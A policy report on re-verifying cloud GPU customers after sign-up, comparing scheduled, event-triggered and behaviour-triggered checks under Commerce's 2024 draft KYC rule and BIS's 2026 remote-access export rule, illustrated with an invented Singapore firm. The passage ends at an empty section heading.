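# Re-verifying cloud compute customers after sign-up: scheduled, event-triggered and behaviour-triggered checks

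## What a sign-up check establishes, and how it goes out of date

Re-verification of cloud compute customers means confirming, some time after an account opens, who holds it, who owns the holder and who uses the machines. It extends know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which businesses use to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. Banks have long used these checks to combat money laundering. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, and officials and researchers have since been working out how to apply KYC to computing power. A sign-up check is done only once, when the account opens, and its results describe the customer on that day. A customer that rents for years will change, and the provider may not notice.

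### What a provider rents out, and to whom

A compute provider rents out processing power, which in this report mainly means clusters of the graphics chips (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. Providers usually offer this as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider owns and houses the hardware and the customer logs in over the internet to run its own software on it. Providers range from data-center operators with a few hundred chips to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold about two-thirds of a market worth roughly $180 billion a year (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

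Providers know a lot about how much computing customers use and rather little about what they use it for. They bill by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, so they can total any customer's computing from their invoices. But they sell privacy as part of the product, and some offer "confidential compute", which is designed to prevent them from seeing the customer's data. They may also know little about the customer itself. When the Department of Commerce asked the industry in 2021 what it collected before opening an account, commenters described no uniform practice beyond an email address and a payment method, according to the preamble of the department's subsequent proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

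Governments want these checks to find three sorts of customer. One is malicious cyber actors, who rent servers to attack from. After an attack they can move quickly to replacement servers at another provider, or buy through a foreign reseller that may not track identities at all.

Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. US export controls restrict their purchases of the most advanced chips. For years they could lawfully rent the same chips abroad, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*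 (2026) traces that position up to November 2026, when BIS narrowed it.

The last sort is the undisclosed developer of a very large AI model. Egan and Heim want governments to be able to identify these developers because models trained at that scale may have dangerous capabilities. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require providers to report foreign customers who train such models. The order was revoked in January 2025, according to a presidential notice on govinfo, the US government's publishing site.

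A cyber actor usually lies about their identity. A restricted company may give its real name but not disclose its parent company. A model developer may be honest about its name and parent company but vague about its project.

### The check, step by step

No single standard governs sign-up checks for compute, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule and Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements largely overlap. The rule's text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Commerce had not finalized the rule when AGORA collected the text in March 2025.

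The provider first collects the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the place from which they will use the service. For a company, it also collects the country of incorporation and the owners' names. Egan and Heim would add proof of incorporation, a tax number, and details of directors and senior managers. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it judged them too burdensome to verify. From this data alone, the provider knows only that somebody gave these answers, that the email address works and that the payment went through.

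The provider then verifies the customer's identity by inspecting documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation, or by comparing the customer's answers with an independent source, such as a government registry. It does this until it has what Commerce's draft calls a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. A successful check shows that the company exists and that a real person with a matching document stands behind the application, but not that the same person will be using the account next month. Some commenters who wrote to Commerce doubted that checks establish identity even at sign-up, arguing that capable cyber actors know how to get past them.

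Then the provider identifies the customer's beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. Under the 2024 proposal, that means anyone with at least 25% of the ownership interests or with substantial control, so if five people hold 20% each, none of them counts on shareholding alone. A provider that asks only about people can also overlook the customer's ultimate parent. For example, a publicly traded company in Shenzhen with thousands of small shareholders may have no 25% owner, but its subsidiaries are still restricted companies. After this step, the provider has the ownership that the customer declared, supported by whatever the registry held at the last filing.

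Screening is the quickest step. The provider checks where the company and its parent are headquartered, and compares the customer and its owners with restricted-party lists. These include the US list of sanctioned persons and the Entity List, which names companies that US exporters may not freely sell to. A clean result means that the names the provider entered did not match the lists that day. Both the names and the lists can change afterwards.

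Last, the customer declares its purpose and whether it will sublet. Providers cannot easily test this statement. Egan and Heim suggest using what a provider already sees, such as the type of cluster, how its GPUs are connected and the chip-hours, since all of these tend to differ between training a model and running a finished one. The declaration proves only that the customer made it, but it gives the provider something to compare later use with.

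### Two years of one customer

Take an invented firm, Tessaline Pte Ltd, a small Singapore company that writes software for reading chest X-rays. It rents 64 GPUs from a provider that carries out every step above with care. On opening day the provider's file looks like this:

| Recorded at sign-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name, company number, office address | Singapore company registry |
| Account opened by a named director | Passport |
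| Two founders own 60% and 40%; no parent company | Registry extract and the firm's statement |
| No match for the firm, its director or its founders | Restricted-party lists of that day |
| Purpose: training X-ray software on 64 GPUs; no subletting | The firm's statement |
| Logins from the Singapore office | IP addresses |

In the seventh month Tessaline wins a contract with a hospital group and raises its order to 1,024 GPUs. Suppose each chip rates about 16,000 in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The account then grows from about 1 million to about 16 million TPP. That is above the 12 million at which the 2026 rule can require a licence, but the threshold counts only computing supplied to or for restricted companies, and Tessaline is not one. Nothing improper has happened, but the declared scale is out of date. The declared purpose may be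 too, because a cluster this size could serve a very different project from the one described at sign-up. Egan and Heim include growth beyond a project's expected scope among the changes providers should watch for. The provider sees this increase at once because it sold the chips, but it can't tell from the order form whether the firm is thriving or doing something else.

In the thirteenth month the founders sell 70% of the shares to a Singapore holding company, whose own parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Tessaline is now a restricted company, and its 16 million TPP now count. Its name, company number, office, director, email address and bank account stay the same. Only the ownership entry in the file is false, and a new search of the lists for "Tessaline" would still come back clean, because the Shenzhen parent is two levels up. Lawyers describe the ownership test in the 2026 rule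 somewhat differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) bases it on the headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises scrutiny of "any direct or indirect ownership or control". The 70% sale falls within both descriptions. Exposure time, the period for which a disqualified user keeps access before anyone detects the change, starts on the day of the sale.

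Five months later, part of the enlarged cluster is idle, and Tessaline sublets 200 GPUs to another firm. The provider has never heard of the subtenant. Under Commerce's 2024 definitions, Tessaline would now be a reseller, though it opened its account as an ordinary user. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) raises the resulting question of who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. If the provider now rechecked Tessaline's identity and owners, it would learn about the sale but not about the subtenant, unless it asked about subletting and got a truthful answer.

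In the twenty-second month a thief steals an engineer's password and uses some of the GPUs to search other companies' networks for weaknesses. This time the theft doesn't make anything in the file about Tessaline's identity or ownership false, and the director could pass again with the same passport. But the provider can no longer assume that whoever logs in belongs to the firm. The access records show an unfamiliar IP address, an odd hour and a new sort of traffic. Commerce's draft had providers record the IP address, date and time of each access by foreign customers for roughly this reason, as part of verifying that the customer still controlled its account. The remedy also differs, because on this point Tessaline is a victim, and the sensible first response is to reset the password and telephone the firm.

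In the ordinary course of business, the provider learns about only one of the four changes, the growth. Tessaline knows about the sale and the subletting but may have reasons not to disclose them, and for a while only the thief knows about the theft.

### Three designs for looking again

A scheduled refresh is re-verification at fixed intervals, usually shorter for riskier customers. With a yearly refresh, the provider would check Tessaline in month 12 and find everything in order apart from the larger order. It would not discover the sale in month 13 until the next check in month 24, an exposure time of eleven months. It would also learn of the subletting then if it asked and Tessaline answered honestly, but it would most likely never detect the stolen password. Asking has some value even when the customer will not answer. BIS applies that logic one step up the supply chain, where a chip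 supplier must treat a recipient's refusal or inability to give enough information as a warning sign (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

Event-triggered re-screening starts when something changes, such as a new owner or a jump in compute use, whatever the date. The provider then repeats the ownership and screening steps and updates the record. Tessaline's larger order would trigger a review in month 7, which would correctly find nothing wrong. The sale would trigger one in month 13, but only if the provider learned of it. Commerce's draft would have made providers require customers to report new beneficial owners, but only honest customers would comply, and not a buyer who wanted the GPUs because he could not rent them in his own name.

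Behaviour-triggered review starts when use no longer fits what the customer declared, such as logins from a new country or a training run on an account opened to serve a finished model. This is the design with a real chance of catching the stolen password, and it has some chance of catching the subletting if the subtenant works differently from Tessaline. It has almost no chance of catching the sale, because a change of shareholders need not alter any job on the cluster. A jump in compute use could count as either behaviour or an event, but it fits better as an event because the provider can see it on the bill without studying what the customer does with the chips.

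Perpetual KYC combines event-triggered re-screening with behaviour-triggered review. A system monitors continuously for both kinds of signal and updates the customer's record as they occur. Some versions replace scheduled checks and others run alongside them. This matters a lot for a customer like Tessaline after the sale, because it may never produce a signal, and a scheduled check may then be the only one it gets.

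### Re-verifying, monitoring and updating the programme

Phrases like "ongoing compliance" conflate three activities. In re-verification, the provider confirms again who holds, owns and uses the account, and corrects its record of the customer. Monitoring tracks the account's activity and produces alerts, which may or may not lead anyone to re-verify the customer. Updating the compliance programme changes the provider's own procedures and need not involve checking any particular customer.

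Commerce's 2024 draft had separate provisions for all of these. It called for risk-based procedures for "periodic continued verification" of what customers had said about themselves. It asked providers to describe the tools they use to detect malicious activity. It would also have required every provider to certify once a year that it had reviewed its identification programme and adjusted it for new services and new threats. The draft set no interval for re-verifying customers, leaving that to each provider's judgement of risk. A provider could therefore have certified its programme on time in month 24 while Tessaline's file still named the two founders as its only owners, if the provider's own procedures had not yet required another check of that account.

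## What the rules require of compute providers after sign-up

Commerce's 2024 draft is not binding, so a US provider that never rechecked Tessaline would not be violating it. The continuing duty now in force comes from a BIS export control rule, which has applied since 19 November 2026 to data centers outside the United States that run advanced American chips. The rule can require a data center to get a licence when an existing customer becomes a restricted company. Neither the draft nor the BIS rule relies mainly on scheduled checks.

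### The 2024 proposal for US providers

The Department of Commerce proposed adding a new subpart to Part 7 of Title 15 of the federal regulations. The November 2026 rule, which amends ten parts between 732 and 774 but not Part 7, did not finalize the proposal, and it appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, because its provisions on foreign resellers and on reporting large training runs came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The identity checks rest on an older order from 2021.

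Section 7.302(f) sets out the continuing duties in two lines. Each provider would keep a written Customer Identification Program with risk-based procedures for making customers report added beneficial owners and for periodically verifying what customers had said about themselves. In the preamble, Commerce says any new beneficial owner would undergo the same identification as the person who opened the account, but the operative text does not repeat this. Its verification steps apply before an account opens, and for new owners paragraph (f) only makes the customer send a notice. A provider would probably infer that it had to identify the new owner, because the notice would otherwise serve no purpose, but one that hadn't done so could argue that the text did not require it.

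The notice is also inconsistent about which changes in ownership count. Paragraph (f) covers only owners whom the customer adds, while the form on which providers would describe their programme refers to any change in ownership, including the removal of owners. If Tessaline's Shenzhen parent is a listed company with scattered shareholders, the sale may add nobody who holds 25%, but it must take at least one founder below that threshold, because the two founders keep only 30% between them. Under paragraph (f), Tessaline could then leave the sale unreported unless somebody at the parent exercised "substantial control", a term on which Commerce was still inviting comments.

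Accounts that are US-owned at sign-up raise a similar difficulty. A provider could leave a customer out of the scheme after establishing that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. According to the preamble, the provider would have to verify the customer if it later gained a foreign owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner. However, the rule's text exempts such accounts from the whole subpart, which seems to include the duty to report new owners.

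Commerce did not define "ongoing verification", but it said more about what should happen when verification fails. The programme would have to set out when the provider would restrict an account, monitor it more closely or close it, and give customers whose information had been stolen some means of redress. Providers would also tell Commerce how many foreign customers remained unverified and, for each one, when the customer got access, what the provider planned to do and by when, and when it would cut off access. A provider would therefore commit to deadlines for individual customers, but it would choose them itself.

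For dormant accounts, Commerce only invited comments on whether a provider should collect identifying information again when a foreign person logs in after more than two years of inactivity. The draft would also let a provider discard its records two years after the last access, so it might have nothing left to compare with the new user's information. This matters more for small rented servers than for GPU clusters, which few customers would pay for and leave idle.

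Commerce treated US resellers as providers in their own right, but let them adopt the programme of the company whose capacity they resell. A US provider would have to make its foreign resellers run programmes too, give Commerce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that a reseller had not corrected failings. The provisions conflict on whether a foreign reseller would have to re-verify anyone. Section 7.303(b) applies the periodic-review paragraph to foreign resellers, while § 7.302(c) and § 7.303(e) cite only the paragraphs before it. This looks like a drafting error, but it affects foreign resellers, which Commerce described as a way for malicious actors to avoid identification.

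The annual certification concerns the provider's programme rather than any particular customer, but it would include the number of times the provider had been unable to verify someone. A provider that rechecked nobody after sign-up would have fewer failures to report than one that rechecked customers every quarter, so the figure could make the least diligent providers look better. Commerce could correct for this only by examining providers itself. The draft would let it inspect programmes, assess compliance yearly or as risk suggested, and request an audit.

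Providers could avoid most of these duties by monitoring behaviour instead. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider that ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written plan for detecting red flags such as anomalous account activity or a report from a victim of identity theft. The provider would respond with steps such as contacting the customer, changing passwords or closing the account. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider took part in an industry consortium for sharing data and cooperated with law enforcement. An exempt provider would no longer need a Customer Identification Program, so it would no longer have to re-verify owners.

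That is a sensible trade for stolen passwords, since the scheme is almost exactly what Tessaline's provider should do in month 22. It would not help with the sale in month 13, which involves no attack. Like the 2021 order behind it, Commerce's exemption is concerned with malicious cyber actors, so a provider could earn it while renting to a restricted company that launched no attacks.

The draft also included an event trigger for training runs. A provider would have 15 days to report after learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty could arise midway through a job. Commerce gave the example of an American company that agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client and then, after adjustments to the training, has reason to believe that the result will be a model it must report. Even an exempt provider would have to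 report. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 affected this part of the draft most.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approached the problem through controls on chips. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect immediately, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The new § 744.24 requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the party doing so knows they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing to or for restricted companies. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

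According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, but only 334 of the newer B200 or 223 of the B300. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, it covers smaller clusters with each generation of chips. A restricted company renting 400 H100s uses about 6.3 million TPP. If its provider moves it to 400 B200s, the figure rises to 14.4 million. A provider that watches only for larger orders would miss the increase because the number of chips is the same.

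Spreading a customer over several sites does not keep it under the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sites with only a digital link count as linked if they work as one by pooling resources, spreading jobs between them or keeping copies of the same data. Two such sites with 400 H100s each for one restricted company would together have about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold.

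It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the computing provided to different restricted companies. Katten describes the limit as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, the National Law Review refers to access provided to covered companies in the plural, and BIS uses both forms in its preamble. The answer determines how small a customer a provider must check. If BIS adds companies together, ten restricted customers with 80 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, and a change of owner at a very small customer could be what takes it over the limit.

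### Evidence of the data center's own checks

Under a BIS note to § 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it did not know about restricted customers must obtain information on the data center's own KYC checks and be able to pass it to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control of the data center's customers by persons in the restricted countries. This is wider than the headquarters test for the licence. According to the National Law Review, BIS explained in its preamble that companies might otherwise restructure or spin off a unit to get round the rule.

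If the data center refuses to give the information or does not have it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The supplier would then need a licence for the sale. The presumption applies even if the data center is hiding nothing and only keeps poor records.

In practice, this ties customer reviews to chip purchases. If a data center buys new hardware every few months, its suppliers will ask about its customers every few months. Once it stops expanding, they will stop asking, even though it may serve the same customers on the same chips for years.

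BIS covers that second data center differently. Export regulations treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can happen without the chip moving. If a data center starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same article notes that BIS can also impose the licence requirement by informing a party of an unacceptable risk, which would give a provider an event trigger it did not have to detect itself.

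Suppose that Tessaline's provider runs its data center in Singapore on exported American chips, and that the sale to the holding company happens with the new rule in force. Under the wording of BIS's preamble, the provider seems to need a licence once a firm with a parent in Shenzhen is using 16 million TPP, even though the provider has only continued to serve a customer. Whether it breaks the rule by continuing without one depends on what it knows. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from conscious disregard of the facts or wilful avoidance of them. A provider that has read about the sale in the newspaper would meet that standard. One that checked Tessaline carefully at sign-up and has heard nothing since has a fair defence, but the defence weakens if it had obvious reasons to ask and chose not to.

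Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the note on customer checks, as the National Law Review quotes it, gives an interval for repeating the checks, so the provider has to judge how often to do them. A yearly refresh would help to show good faith, and so would a well-run system of event triggers. The rule as described includes no preference between the two.

BIS did set one deadline. A data center that was already supplying restricted companies above the threshold before publication, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date (17 February 2027, counting calendar days) or face future export restrictions. To find out whether this applies to it, an operator has to check its whole customer list. Katten puts a review for restricted-country ownership among the most immediate priorities, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) suggests reviewing computing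 allocations as well. The transition in effect requires operators to re-screen existing accounts once, at least if they suspect they may be near the threshold, but does not require them to do so again.

BIS does not require a licence for computing that runs commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. According to Legal 500, this exclusion comes with reporting requirements and does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. A restricted company could qualify at first and later lose the exclusion by adding a generative feature to its recommendations. Its owner, address, chips and bill would all be unchanged, so the provider would have to ask the customer or study its workload to find out.

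### The older control and the 50 percent reading

BIS also announced a new interpretation of Section 744.23(a)(3), a control dating from October 2023 that restricts exports of advanced chips to third countries when they are "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The industry had mostly taken this to mean chips that such a company would own or possess. BIS now also counts chips whose computing power goes to the company over the internet, and the National Law Review describes a 50 percent test under which the control applies when a restricted company is the data center's main user. BIS holds that the prohibition has existed since 2023 because it regards this as the meaning of the old text. The National Law Review is openly sarcastic about that claim, noting that companies had been renting out such capacity in apparent compliance with the law as BIS enforced it.

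The 50 percent reading can cover data centers far below 12 million TPP. If a restricted company rents 260 of the 500 H100s in a data center with about 7.9 million TPP, it has 52% of the chips and is the main user. The share can also change without the restricted company doing anything. If it rents 240 of the 500 chips and other customers rent the rest, it has 48%. If one of them then gives up 100 chips, the restricted company has 60% of those still in use. Whether that counts depends on whether BIS measures the share against capacity in use or capacity installed. If it uses capacity in use, a provider would have to re-examine one customer because another gave up chips.

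### Data centers inside the United States

BIS wrote § 744.24 to apply to data centers "wherever located", but the National Law Review interprets it as excluding those in the United States. The section restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving chips from a US factory or warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. BIS's note on customer checks also refers to the "foreign data center". On this reading, a restricted company that rents 2,000 H100s triggers the licence requirement if the chips are in Malaysia but not if they are in Virginia.

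The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to verify the foreign customer's identity and keep that information accurate, but not to turn the customer away for having a parent in Shenzhen. US sanctions still forbid serving anyone on the sanctions list, which is a reason to re-screen names, although most restricted companies are not on it. The table shows what the two texts would require of Tessaline's provider, depending on where it operates and assuming Commerce had finalized its draft.

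| Change at Tessaline | US provider under the 2024 draft | Foreign data center under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Month 7: growth to 1,024 GPUs | Nothing, unless the provider learns of a reportable training run | No licence, because Tessaline is not restricted |
| Month 13: sale to a firm with a Shenzhen parent | Tessaline must report any new beneficial owner | Licence needed once the provider knows |
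| Month 18: subletting of 200 GPUs | Provider must require Tessaline, now a foreign reseller, to identify its own customers | The computing already counts through Tessaline's parent |
| Month 22: stolen password | Access records, and the provider's own tools for detecting attacks | No specific duty |

Today the Virginia provider has the duties in neither column.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

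The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS appears to be expanding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind its controls, because it would now regulate a service that foreign companies provide as well as the chips they own. BIS previously took the opposite position on cloud computing because a provider ships nothing to its user. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change the statute, apparently because it believed Congress needed to act first.

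BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to send these chips to restricted companies, and it makes little sense to forbid selling them a machine but permit renting it to them. Export law has also long restricted what buyers do with controlled goods after delivery. That argument is strongest at the moment of sale, when a supplier knows that a new cluster is meant for a restricted tenant. It is weaker for the provider in Singapore, which bought its chips lawfully and for which the only change since is who owns one of its customers. If a court accepted WilmerHale's doubts, the duty that follows a customer's change of owner would probably be the first struck down, and it is the part that matters most for re-verification.

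The rule may also lack strong support within the government. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. On 18 November 2026, WilmerHale still described the Act as proposed. If it does not pass before the Congress considering it ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. Passage would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule, but would not by itself set when providers must recheck customers. BIS would still have to write that into its regulations.

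### Conditions on chip sales and rules abroad

BIS can also require continuing checks through licence conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China and Macau includes the condition that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. Because the condition covers how the recipient will run the machines, a single check on delivery day would hardly satisfy it.

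The November rule widened the scope for such conditions by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. US-headquartered recipients that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. BIS regards these countries as likely points of diversion, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that restricted companies had been renting capacity in Southeast Asia in particular. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to write their own rules.

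Malaysia may be the first to do so. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help the government count chips and notice a cluster that uses more electricity than its declared hardware should. They would not show who had rented the chips or whether the tenant's owner had changed since the lease began.

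## The case for checking at sign-up and then acting on reports

Many of the companies that would have to re-verify customers think they would do more good by screening new accounts for fraud, watching for abuse and acting quickly on reports of it. Cloud providers, trade associations and some civil-liberties and consumer groups made this case to the Department of Commerce in response to its 2021 advance notice and again after its 2024 draft. Many of them opposed any compulsory identity checks, even at sign-up.

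Not all of the 21 comments on the 2021 notice took this view. According to the Department of Commerce's summary, commenters generally supported verifying every prospective customer, though most worried about the cost, and some wanted no exemptions. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued that the rules should also cover web hosting and domain registration. But the first attempt to write rules stalled amid industry pushback, according to Allison and Triolo, so the providers got more of what they wanted.

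Opponents of the 2024 draft relied heavily on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The committee concluded in its working draft that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. Executives of Amazon and Broadcom chaired the subcommittee responsible, and staff from Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it, so the finding is hardly independent of the industry that quotes it. The finding is also a judgement based on briefings. The committee heard of no rigorous studies comparing the options, and one government briefer had no data on whether the requirement would be useful.

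### Adversaries who pass the check

The people governments most want to stop are also the best at getting through an identity check. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that they would "lie and cheat" by paying with stolen cards, posing as other people, hiding behind shell companies or buying accounts that somebody else had already verified. Briefers told NSTAC that state-backed hackers could pass as Americans by using hijacked US internet addresses, US phone numbers and US postal addresses. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote with ten other associations that such customers would not give genuine details and that requiring those details would not deter anyone.

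If that is right, a second check adds little, because the impostor still has the papers that worked the first time. Suppose 100 impostors apply and the sign-up check catches 40. An independent later check of the same quality would catch 24 of the remaining 60, but one that only asks for the same stolen passport again may catch none. It would do better if the passport's owner had since reported the theft, or if a registry had struck off the shell company, but a provider can't count on either.

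This argument is good for customers who lied at sign-up, but much weaker for those who told the truth and then changed. Tessaline's two founders really did own the company in month 1, so nobody needed to forge anything, and checking the registry again after the sale would at least show a new shareholder. ITIF's last example, the purchase of a verified account, also counts against relying on sign-up checks, since the original holder passed honestly and the buyer never faced a check. Asking the account holder to prove their identity again might stop that buyer.

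### Accounts that last two days

Malicious cyber actors also move too fast for scheduled checks to catch them. NSTAC describes them setting up servers within hours or minutes, dismantling them after use and starting again with another provider or another fraudulent account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* also describes them abandoning accounts before anyone can investigate. If an attacker opens an account on Monday and leaves on Wednesday, a monthly check comes four weeks too late and a yearly one almost a year too late. Re-screening for new owners would not help either, because the account never gets a new owner.

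For this kind of abuse, the argument against scheduled checks seems to me decisive, but it applies nearly as strongly to some of the alternatives providers offer. An abuse report that arrives on Thursday is also too late to stop this attacker, though it may help the provider recognize him next time. NSTAC acknowledges that the legal procedures for getting information or approving a disruption can take longer than these actors stay in one place. The attackers' speed favours automatic detection in the first hours.

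Training a large model, by contrast, can take months. A job needing five million GPU-hours would occupy a cluster of 1,024 GPUs for about 200 days, so a quarterly check would fall due at least twice during training. A company that also serves the finished model needs computing for as long as it has users. The developer could try to copy the hackers by splitting the job and moving it between accounts, but each move would require a fresh identity and another large cluster, which are hard to get quickly. NSTAC reports that some providers limit how much computing a new customer can use and raise the limit as trust builds. Under that policy, a provider's largest customers would not be new ones.

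Even in cybercrime, a short attack can come from an old account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. An attacker may buy access to an account that has been open for years and use it for an afternoon. A refresh that closed accounts whose holders no longer answered would remove some of these accounts from the market.

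### Friction for ordinary customers

Most people who rent servers are presumably up to no harm, although NSTAC found that nobody had documented the scale of abuse well. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, argued that the draft would still require them to identify every customer, because they could exempt a customer only after verifying that the customer was American. The coalition also feared that the definition of IaaS was loose enough to cover blogging platforms and family photo storage. Commerce's low estimate was that the rules would apply to 25 providers, but the coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 companies was a closer match.

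The two sides also disagreed widely about the cost of each check. Commerce estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells KYC software. In that survey, a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500, or 13 to 115 times Commerce's figure. The comparison probably overstates the burden, because global banks review large corporate clients in more depth than the draft required of cloud companies. But Commerce's figure looks low for any customer with a complicated ownership structure. One coalition member thought that setting up a programme would cost a smaller company more than $1 million and take at least a year of engineering work.

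The coalition's strongest objection to re-verification concerned customers' owners. It said that providers rarely ask who owns their customers, and that many customers consider this a commercial secret. The draft would require providers to collect ownership information, verify it and keep it current, which the coalition said would in all likelihood be "practically impossible".

Privacy groups were more concerned about the people whose documents providers would hold. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) asked Commerce to reduce the proposal's privacy risks, including the creation of new targets for malicious actors. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected that identity checks by "any and all" infrastructure providers threaten free speech as well as commerce. According to one NSTAC briefer, people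 living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security services would find out. A refresh makes these problems somewhat worse, because each round gives a provider new documents to store and customers another reason to leave.

The cost of rechecking depends on how many customers the rule covers. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 rent large GPU clusters. Rechecking everyone once a year would cost $390,000 at Commerce's price and $45 million at the top of the bank range. Rechecking only the 20 would cost $90,000 even at the bank's highest price, which is small next to what such customers pay. The cost objection is therefore mainly to checking everyone, and it supports limiting the checks to large users at least as well as it supports dropping them. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service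 providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft's filing on the 2024 draft leaned the same way, asking Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep the data with the most potential.

The 2026 rule is narrower than the draft in this respect, because a provider with one restricted customer renting ten chips is far below the licence threshold. But if BIS adds up usage across all of a data center's restricted customers, the provider needs to know who owns the small ones too.

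### Customers who go elsewhere

A provider that asks customers for more information can lose business to one that doesn't. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected this to be worst among business customers, who would have to provide ownership details and keep them updated, and could avoid doing so by choosing a foreign provider. NSTAC heard from one company that had lost business in a country with such rules because customers did not want to give the extra information. NSTAC's briefers also worried that Alibaba and Huawei would gain most, particularly in emerging markets. ITIF, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) that the plan could undermine trust in American clouds while Washington was negotiating a new data-transfer agreement with the European Union.

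The argument also applies to security. If attackers move to uncooperative foreign hosts, US investigators can no longer demand records from the provider, and American companies lose the chance to spot the attackers. That seems right for cyber abuse, where attackers can use any cheap server.

Neither version works as well for advanced chips. The 2024 draft would have applied based on the provider's nationality, so a customer could have escaped it by switching to a provider from another country. The 2026 rule covers American chips in foreign data centers, so a restricted company that leaves one provider in Malaysia for another faces the same threshold. It can still look for a provider that asks fewer questions or uses chips the rule does not cover. On the National Law Review's reading, the rule leaves out data centers inside the United States, which would give customers an incentive to move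 to American providers. The rule is meant to make providers lose restricted customers. The loss to worry about is honest customers leaving because of the paperwork, which commenters warn about but give hardly any numbers for.

### Fraud controls, abuse desks and government notices

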